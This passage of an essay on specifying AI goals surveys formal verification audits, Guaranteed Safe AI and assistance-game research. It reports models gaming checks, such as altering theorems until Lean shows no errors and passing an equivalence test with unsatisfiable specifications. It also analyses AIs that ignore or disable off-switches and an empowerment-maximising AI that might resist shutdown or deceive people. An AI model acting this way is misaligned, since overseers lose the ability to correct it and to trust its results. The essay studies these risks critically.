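The criticism proved fair. Sosso and colleagues ran three AI agents on CLEVER's problems and found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. The people who built the benchmark accepted every finding. In 48 cases the writer had made a mistake in Lean, such as misplacing an "and". In 21, the writer had misread the description. The exercises were short, and people had prepared them carefully as a standard for judging machines.

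| Task | Best result in 2025 | Best agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a specification and prove it equivalent to the reference | 3 of 161 | 67 of 161 |
| Write a program and prove that it meets the reference | 14 of 161 | 105 of 161 |
| Both | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 |
| Write a defensible specification and a program proved to meet it | Not measured | 151 of 157 |

The later agents had better tools and more time as well as stronger models. The last row leaves out four problems with faults elsewhere, two of which depended on unsolved questions in mathematics. That row is also the least certain result, because AI agents judged which specifications were defensible. Sosso and colleagues inspected the work of the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, but not all of the other agents' work.

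The agents also proved programs correct against flawed reference specifications. Claude did so for 34 problems, most often when the flaw had weakened the specification. Comparing two independently written specifications exposed far more of the errors than trying to prove a program correct. Designers of an economic specification could do the same by having two groups write the floors separately and using a machine to search for a case where the two versions disagree.

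Some disagreements did not involve a mistake. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write every reasonable reading of each of 105 problem descriptions. It produced 290 readings in total, but only 15 matched the reference. The readings differed most often over unusual inputs, for example whether the program has to handle an empty list. Someone similarly has to decide whether "the poorest fifth" includes prisoners, people with no fixed address and students whose parents are rich.

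Another weakness of the equivalence test was that it counted any two specifications as equivalent if no program could satisfy either of them, and Claude passed it twice in this way. A world model has a similar problem if its assumptions contradict one another, because every statement then follows from them, including "this plan is safe". A careful verifier would therefore also have to show that at least one possible history fits all the assumptions.

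### Theorems from textbooks

Mathematics offers a cleaner test of translation because the meaning of a theorem is usually settled. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean. The books contain no formal versions to compare with. A translation passed if Lean accepted it as well formed and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

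| System | Well formed | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with Lean's error messages | 89.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.2 with error messages, search and a drafting tool | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Only GPT-5.2 judged the last two systems. Letting the older model see Lean's error messages helped a great deal, but it also raised the number of well-formed translations with the wrong meaning from 9 to 76. The model kept revising until Lean reported no errors, and some revisions changed the theorem. This is another example of Goodhart's law, with the absence of errors as the proxy.

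In one case, the textbook states that a non-empty group of matrices (square grids of numbers) contains the identity matrix if multiplying or inverting its members never leads outside the group. Some matrices have no inverse, but Lean's library defines their "inverse" as zero for convenience. A set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions, although it does not contain the identity. Three mathematically trained human reviewers scored this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10. The error made the statement false, so a search for a proof would fail. Another translation turned one of a theorem's conditions into something that always holds, which is harder to notice.

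Human reviewers agreed with the two judges on 54 of 59 translations randomly sampled from a different system. The judges rarely accepted a bad translation but sometimes rejected a good one. Such checks rely on fairly little human labelling. Two of the three human-labelled sets that *MechAlign* (2026) lists for assessing faithfulness contain only 200 items.

GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by Astra and Opus 5.5, but two newer models reviewed them and found real errors in only 4. One reviewer was Opus 5.5 itself, and this kind of review had missed about one error in six when Zhang and colleagues tested it against human labels. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, the improvement over GPT-5.2 is large.

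It creates a new problem for the people who do the checking. If a share *e* of translations is wrong, and the judge rejects a share *f* of good ones and accepts a share *m* of bad ones, the share of rejections that are real errors is

*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*).

If *f* and *m* are both 10 per cent and 30 per cent of translations are wrong, 79 per cent of rejections catch real errors. If only 1 per cent of translations are wrong, just 8 per cent of rejections do. Reviewers who see eleven false alarms for every real error may stop reading carefully. If one rule in 200 is wrong, a specification with 1,000 rules still contains about five mistakes.

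Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues, like Dalrymple, that the specification can be modest, and adds that other AI systems can search the rules for surprising consequences. Such a search is a good answer to the slip about benefits, since anyone shown the plan that impoverishes everyone would see the mistake. It works less well for the target half of a specification, because someone has to decide what "richer" means before it can be translated faithfully, whereas the meaning of a textbook theorem is already settled.

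In the revised thesis for Safeguarded AI, Ammann accepts that as machines take over the proofs, trust in the results depends more and more on the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore spends part of its money on tools that help people find edge cases and hidden assumptions.

### Finding the proof

Optimism has held up best about proof itself. Replying to critics, Ammann cited a rise in scores from 26 to 63 per cent in one year on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems. In the 2026 audit by Sosso and colleagues, GPT-5.4 wrote programs and proved them correct for 72 of the 78 problems whose reference and other fixed parts were sound.

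Those programs were single functions, and the effort of proving software correct has historically grown much faster than the software's size. Controllers that contain neural networks are even harder to verify, because they can pass through too many states for older methods to handle. The revised thesis proposes certificates for these controllers that do not trace their behaviour step by step.

A pendulum with friction loses energy whenever it moves, so we know, without tracing every swing, that it must eventually come to rest. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that can be used in the same way as energy for other systems. For a power grid, it might measure how far the grid is from stable operation. If the function falls in every state the grid can reach, the grid returns to stability. Where no person could write down such a function, researchers now train neural networks to serve as one and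 use a separate checker to confirm that they work.

An untrusted AI can still choose which plan to propose from all those that provably meet the specification. Ammann therefore wants the verifier to show, where possible, that a solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. If a million plans would pass, its choice can carry about 20 bits, enough to single out a plan that harms something the specification leaves out. Where requiring a unique solution is too demanding, Ammann suggests limiting the AI's freedom to choose. A target such as 20 per cent growth within ten years would leave the AI a great deal of that freedom.

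### What the world model leaves out

The strongest criticism concerns the world model. In a reply, Ammann calls Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification one of the two most substantive critiques. Dickson argues from the fact that proofs apply to symbols. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out design errors in the landing computer of the Perseverance Mars rover, but their proof did not cover the landing or what would happen if a transistor failed. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

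He argues that the most serious threats involve people and living things, which nobody can model in full. A leading simulation from 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life. The data needed for fuller models are also missing. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, took up 1.4 petabytes. He expects guarantees to cover, at best, rough approximations over short periods.

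Dickson also describes supporters as hoping for failure rates of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that this is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, whose specifications can limit the probability of harm without requiring it to be zero. He is right about their paper, but a calculated probability is only as reliable as the model used to calculate it.

Ammann's main reply is that a model can be incomplete and still be true. If it gives a range for an uncertain quantity, such as the elasticity in the tax example, the range only has to contain the real value. She calls this sound over-approximation.

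It is hard to keep the range narrow enough to be useful. Suppose economists can establish only that a certain plan will change the consumption of the poorest fifth by between −1 and +3 per cent a year. After ten years, consumption could be 10 per cent lower or 34 per cent higher, or anywhere in between. A verifier could certify the 95 per cent floor for five years but not for six, even if steady growth is the most likely result. One critic commenting on Ammann's post called it "risible" to claim that sound bounds would be tight enough to be useful. That seems too sweeping for machines, but it is a fair worry about economies, where even a bound of −1 per cent would be hard to defend in a financial crisis.

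A bound can be easier to establish than an exact prediction, as an example from biology shows. To predict exactly how a virus would affect someone, scientists might have to simulate the whole body. To show that it can't infect people, Ammann suggests checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, it is harmless in that respect. Because the test is cautious, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

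In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that proposals in this area require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Much human RNA has no known function, and the calculations would involve quantum chemistry. Ammann's test requires far less than simulating a body, but its guarantee still depends on knowing every route into a cell.

In the discussion of Ammann's post, Steve Omohundro, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, proposed a simpler approach in which a biosafety board lists the DNA sequences that a synthesis machine may produce, and the proof shows only that the machine produces nothing else. Governments could likewise give an AI a list of permitted policies. That would make the proof much easier, but governments would have to judge the effects of each policy themselves, which is the hard part.

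### Short guarantees and a way back

Another defence is to prove safety only a short way ahead at a time. In a black-box simplex architecture, an advanced controller works alongside a simpler, more cautious one. The verifier only has to prove, a couple of steps ahead, that the cautious controller could still bring the system back, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. If the next steps would put the system beyond recovery, the cautious controller takes over.

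The critic who doubted the bounds thought it sensible to monitor whether incoming data still fit the world model, but thought anyone who really had a guarantee wouldn't need to. This is a partly fair objection to the word "guaranteed". But the proof holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring helps test whether it is, so it is reasonable to want both a proof and monitoring.

Neither defence carries over easily to economic policy. A grid operator can see a fault almost at once and switch to another controller. A government may learn only after several years that a reform has failed, and reversing the reform does not reopen the factories that closed because of it. The government would also need separate evidence that a cautious backup policy could restore the economy.

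### Must the model include every unknown software flaw?

Dalrymple's plan raises a similar question about computers. Suppose a certified AI manages benefit payments, and one bank's software has an undiscovered flaw. If the world model represents that software as working correctly, the proof doesn't cover an attack that uses the flaw. The AI might even find the flaw itself, since a plan that exploits it could look safe in the model.

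The model could avoid listing every flaw by treating any unverified computer as able to do anything its connections allow. A plan would then have to be safe whatever those computers did. This is sound, but most of an economy's computers are unverified. If the model allowed every bank to send any payment at any moment, the verifier would reject almost every plan.

The other solution is to replace the most important software with software that has been proved correct. This gives ARIA's turn towards cybersecurity a purpose beyond the firewall itself, because researchers can later model each verified component with narrower assumptions. Verification removes only some flaws, though, since proofs about programs usually assume that the hardware works and that nobody bribes the operator.

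People must also establish that the system they have is the one the proof is about. Dickson points out that a buyer who receives a proof about a machine cannot easily confirm that the machine's circuits match the design. The revised thesis lists this as an open problem. In a national programme, the mismatches would include every case where an official applies the plan differently from how it was written.

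### From a power grid to a national economy

Ammann thinks the method suits well-understood systems without chaotic behaviour, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do, unless their actions average out.

Averaging can work very well. If a million households each have an independent one-in-two chance of turning on a heater, the number that do will almost certainly be within 2,000 of 500,000. But if they all hear a rumour that their bank is failing, their decisions are no longer independent. People also react to economic policy, as the simulated workers did when they timed their income to avoid tax.

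An AI whose task is to change incomes across a country needs a model that accurately predicts how its actions affect the economy. A coarse model would not be enough, even if the AI acted only briefly and people inspected the results before letting it continue. Supporters could plausibly argue that those limits make a coarse model enough for an AI whose task is to run a grid without hurting anyone.

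The table compares some possible uses. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and real systems vary.

| System | What the model must describe | When errors show | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Program, hardware and network traffic | Often at once, but a hidden intrusion can last for months | Block all traffic |
| Insulin pump | The device and a range of patients' responses | Minutes to hours | A fixed dose and an alarm |
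| Power grid | Known physics, equipment and total demand | Seconds to hours | Conventional controls |
| Medicine supply chain | Stocks, transport and the choices of many firms | Days to months | Reserve stocks and manual ordering |
| National economy | The behaviour of everyone in it, including their response to the plan | Months to decades | None that reliably undoes the damage |

There is much less evidence of working systems towards the bottom of the table. The certified programs in the 2026 audit are real results, but each is a single small function. In early comments on Ammann's reply, even a defender agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet, but said the research was too new to call vaporware. The medicine supply-chain team in ARIA's programme is now working with industrial partners, but ARIA's overview does not report a finished system in which a proof controls what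 an AI may do to a physical supply chain or grid. The revised thesis puts cybersecurity first, followed by energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

Certifying a power grid therefore seems realistic, though harder than certifying a firewall. Certifying medical devices is feasible where doctors can set firm limits on how patients respond. A certificate for the whole ten-year sample specification is far beyond anything demonstrated so far, and better proof software alone would not bring it much closer.

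Governments could still use proofs for parts of the job. They can prove that payments software never pays a pensioner less than the legal amount, whatever happens to the economy, as long as the hardware works and the money is there. Proofs could also cover food reserves, because a rule to keep a year's supply of grain in store is easier to check than a forecast that the poor will be able to afford bread, although somebody still has to distribute the grain. Neither proof could show that a plan will make the country richer and less unequal.

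## Should the AI be given a fixed goal at all?

Welfare indices, checked descriptions and formal specifications all require people to state in advance what a good world looks like. Stuart Russell considers this a mistake, because people can't state what they want completely and correctly. He wants to replace the "standard model" of a fixed objective with machines that aim to satisfy people's preferences, start out unsure what those are, and learn about them from people's behaviour. Such a machine would treat "make the world richer and less unequal" as evidence of what the speaker wants.

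### A payoff only one player knows

*Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book, argues that assistance games could be the core of a way to control superintelligent AI. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines such a game for a human and a robot who always receive the same payoff. Both try to maximise the expected value of

Σ *γ*^(*t*−1) × *R*(state, human's action, robot's action; *θ*),

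where *t* counts the steps of the game and *γ* (gamma) sets how much later payoffs matter. *θ* (theta) describes what the human wants. The human knows *θ*, but the robot has to infer it from what the human does. The robot therefore still has a fixed objective, the human's payoff, but nobody has to write down what that payoff depends on.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses a simple case to explain why such a robot would accept correction. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or let the human decide. Suppose an AI has drafted a land reform. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that people would value the reform at +10 and a 30 per cent chance that they would value it at −20. The expected payoffs are:

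- Act at once: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1
- Do nothing: 0
- Ask someone who will block the reform if it is bad: 0.7 × 10 = 7

Asking is worth 6 more than acting because it removes the bad outcomes and keeps the good ones, so disabling the off-switch would lower the AI's own expected payoff.

### The stated goal as evidence

People will still give machines goals, and *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to interpret them. It treats a stated goal as evidence of what its designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her goal doesn't mention it, and a robot that takes the goal literally may drive through lava.

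Their method assumes that designers usually choose goals that work well where they expect to use them:

*P*(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(*β* × true value of the resulting behaviour in the expected situations).

*β* (beta) measures how good the designer is at choosing goals. Where there is no lava, a true goal that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour, so Alice's instructions support both equally. The robot therefore treats both goals as possible and picks the route whose worst outcome under either goal is best, which avoids the lava.

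Suppose designers choose Sen's index to represent the goal sentence after testing it only on tax reforms in which nobody died. They may want the index itself or the index minus 100 for each death, and both goals fit the test results equally well. In the five-person economy, letting the poorest person die scores 31.9 on the index, and a transfer from richest to poorest scores 27.2. If each death subtracts 100, letting the person die scores −68.1 and the transfer still scores 27.2. A cautious AI that compares actions by their worst-case scores therefore chooses the transfer.

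This seems to be progress on unlisted attributes. In some experiments, the robot received 50 raw measurements and no label for lava, but it entered lava less often than a robot that followed the goal literally. The method worked less well when a classifier had already sorted the terrain into known types. An AI that has only income records would face a similar problem, because overwork and a pay rise can look the same in those records.

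Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the method also makes the robot avoid good surprises, so it would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava. A world without poverty is unfamiliar too, so a sufficiently cautious AI might never try to create one. The researchers expect the robot will need to ask its designer further questions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the robot more evidence by letting the designer write a separate goal for each situation. A government could state one goal for a famine and another for a boom, and the AI would look for preferences that explain both.

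### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In this game, a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft from a blueprint that the AI assistant cannot see. Both gain a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and both lose a point for each mistake.

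A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing because most of its early guesses lost points. Its best version built 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It predicts the blueprint and the person's next move, then searches through possible sequences of moves. Working with the same simulated builder, it built 27 per cent of the house.

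The team also compared AssistanceZero with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper. A more realistic simulated builder needed 245 actions to build alone, 241 with the imitation-trained assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero. Sixteen people then tried both assistants and a human expert. They rated the imitation-trained assistant's helpfulness 1.7 on a five-point scale, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the expert's 4.0. Some were impressed that AssistanceZero often removed similar blocks after they removed a wrong one.

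These results show that a machine can be useful without knowing the goal in advance. But each builder had an exact blueprint, and nobody has such a blueprint for a better world. The experiment also did not test whether the assistant would let someone switch it off. In one variant of the standard algorithm, the team rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the person from building in order to place the blocks itself.

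Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way, with one language model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the chatbot completed it. This would encourage the chatbot to ask questions, but the objective would again be a language model's judgement.

Work in 2026 has focused on making these games easier to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) finds exact solutions for cases where the robot can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who learn over many rounds. Its efficient algorithms approach at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 per cent, of the reward the best pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false.

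### When the machine stops asking

The AI considering the land reform asks because it is unsure what people want. As it learns more, it has less to gain from asking, and people sometimes give the wrong answer. The table gives the AI's expected payoffs.

| AI's confidence that the reform is good | Act at once | Ask someone who is never wrong | Ask someone who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
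| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.5 |

When the AI is 99 per cent confident, it does better by ignoring a person who is wrong one time in 20. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference, meaning that once the AI has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot never disables its off-switch if the human is fully rational. If the human makes mistakes, the robot leaves the switch working only when the robot is uncertain, and even then it may disable it.

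One reply is that an AI that knows what people want should sometimes overrule them, as a self-driving car should ignore a toddler who presses the stop button on a motorway. This is reasonable if the AI is right. But *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that an AI with a mistaken model of human preferences may ignore a shutdown command, and that the usual fixes can fail. If the AI's model can't represent people's attachment to family land, for example, more evidence won't correct it, and when farmers try to stop the reform, the AI will treat their objections as mistakes.

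*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a better reply that doesn't rely on uncertainty. It changes how a goal scores actions so that the AI accepts updates, because it gains nothing from refusing them. It proves that, under certain conditions, the AI performs just as well as it would with the original goal until the first update, even if it knows its goal exactly. This would keep the off-switch working for an AI told to maximise Sen's index, but it would not stop the AI from letting the poorest person die before anyone noticed. Revising an objective periodically has the same weakness.

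### Telling mistakes from preferences

To learn what people value from how they behave, a machine needs a model of how they make mistakes. Suppose a low-paid worker votes against a tax on inheritances above a million pounds. She may think the tax is unfair, or she may wrongly believe that she would have to pay it. If she is mistaken, a machine that assumes voters are well informed will conclude that she cares less about equality than she does.

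In Minecraft experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues found that an assistant's performance depended heavily on the model of the human builder used to train it. They tested eight models. Assistants did worst when trained with the two that assumed nearly optimal play. Those two models completed about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25 per cent. The best models combined planning with imitation of real players, and needed only 18 recorded sessions from five people.

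This is encouraging, because it suggests that a modest amount of data can greatly improve a model of human error. But the researchers could recognise a misplaced block as a mistake because they knew which blueprint each person was following, and they would not have the same knowledge of what the worker was trying to achieve by voting.

### Whose payoff?

An assistance game has one human, but the goal sentence concerns everyone. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) consider a robot that serves many people with different preferences. They point out that impossibility theorems about voting apply to this case, and that people may mislead the robot to get the outcome they prefer.

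In the version they analyse, people first show their preferences by choosing among options, and the robot then chooses for everyone. A person who misleads the robot by pretending to prefer an option has to choose it and accept a lower payoff until the robot takes over. This reduces the incentive to mislead but doesn't settle how to weigh one person's payoff against another's. Their robot maximises the sum of payoffs, which gives no priority to the worst-off, so many people who want a less unequal world would reject that rule. Designers could use a bargaining rule instead, but they would still have to choose which one.

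### More options for those who have fewest

A third approach is to have the AI increase people's power to pursue whatever goals they may have, instead of guessing what they want. Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose this in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, arguing that people's goals change and that behaviour can't fully reveal them. Their idea of power draws on Amartya Sen's later work, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be.

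Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive a revised version from a list of axioms. For each person and each possible goal, the AI estimates *C*, the probability that the person would achieve the goal if they had it, with a discount for delay. The person's effective number of options is

*X* = Σ *C*^*ζ*.

They suggest setting *ζ* (zeta) to 2, so that reliable options count for more. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has an *X* of 2, while four goals with a 50 per cent chance each give an *X* of only 1. The power of everyone at a given moment is then

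*P* = −log₂ Σ (1/*X*^*ξ*).

The sum covers all the people, and *ξ* (xi) sets how much extra weight goes to those with few options. If *ξ* is 1, the AI tries to reduce the sum of 1/*X*. Suppose five people have 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, which gives a sum of 0.97. Doubling the options of the person with 2 reduces the sum to 0.72, while doubling the options of the person with 32 reduces it only to 0.95.

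For a fixed population, this ranks outcomes exactly as Atkinson's measure does when ε is 1 + *ξ*, with options in place of income. It therefore avoids the levelling-down problem, since taking options from the best-off person never raises the score unless someone else gains. It also fixes some faults of the income measures, because falsified records give nobody more options and people who work every waking hour can pursue fewer goals.

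The main experiment so far is very small. A simulated person stood behind a locked door in a gridworld, and the robot did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The test included only one person, so it couldn't show how the robot would treat inequality. In related work, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) trains a coding assistant to take programmers as far as the next important decision and leave that decision to them. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found in simulations that an assistant trained to empower one user can take power away from a bystander, which is why weighing people against each other matters.

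### Does the power objective escape the old problems?

If the dead drop off the list, the death of the poorest person still counts as a large improvement, because the sum in the example falls from 0.97 to 0.47. Heitzig and Potham's model uses a fixed list of people that keeps the dead. If the dead person has an *X* of 1, the sum rises to 1.47 and the death counts as a loss. Births are harder to handle. Every new person adds to the sum unless their options are unlimited, so preventing a birth improves the score even if the child would have been rich. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that questions about population and about who counts as human remain open.

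The formula also counts all goals equally. Someone who can choose among 16 flavours of toothpaste has as many options as someone who can make four independent yes-or-no decisions about work, marriage, religion and where to live. Designers could leave trivial goals off the list, but they would then be deciding which parts of life matter.

Another difficulty is deciding how strongly to protect the people with the fewest options. When *ξ* is 1, taking away one person's last choice can be worthwhile if two other people go from 2 options to more than 4. To rule out such trades even when everyone else in a world of 8 billion people gains, again starting from 2 options each, *ξ* would have to be about 33. The AI would then give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the fewest options.

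The AI never tries to learn people's actual goals, so it can't reach a point where it knows those goals and stops listening to people. It would also ask people to confirm their commands. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, a person gives the wrong command 10 per cent of the time, and asking once more raises the person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 0.89 to 0.96.

But the AI has its own reason to resist shutdown. Heitzig and Potham expect it to allow a pause button in most cases but to disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. It might disable the pause button too if people relied heavily on the AI, for example to run a country's food supply. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them to cooperate. Heitzig and Potham are unsure whether such behaviour is undesirable,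 since the AI would do these things only when they increased human power by their measure. I find this hard to accept, because people would most need the off-switch if that measure were wrong.

### What people still have to write down

| Approach | What people supply in advance | What sets the weight on equality |
|---|---|---|
| Sen's or Atkinson's measure | The complete formula | The formula |
| Armstrong's 2017 construction | Variables, their descriptions and the changes wanted | The required fall in the Gini |
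| Formal specification | Floors, targets and a world model | The target |
| Inverse reward design | A rough goal, the situations it was meant for and a range of possible true goals | The true goals that fit the evidence |
| Assistance game | A range of possible goals and a model of how people behave | The rule for combining payoffs |
| Human power | A range of possible goals, a world model and a model of how people behave | *ξ* |

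The last three approaches do not require a description of a good world. Assistance games and the power objective instead need a model of how people behave, which is easier to test because researchers can compare its predictions with what people do. Researchers cannot use such a test to decide whether *ξ* should be 1 or 33, or whether to add up everyone's payoffs, and people who disagree about inequality will disagree about those choices too.
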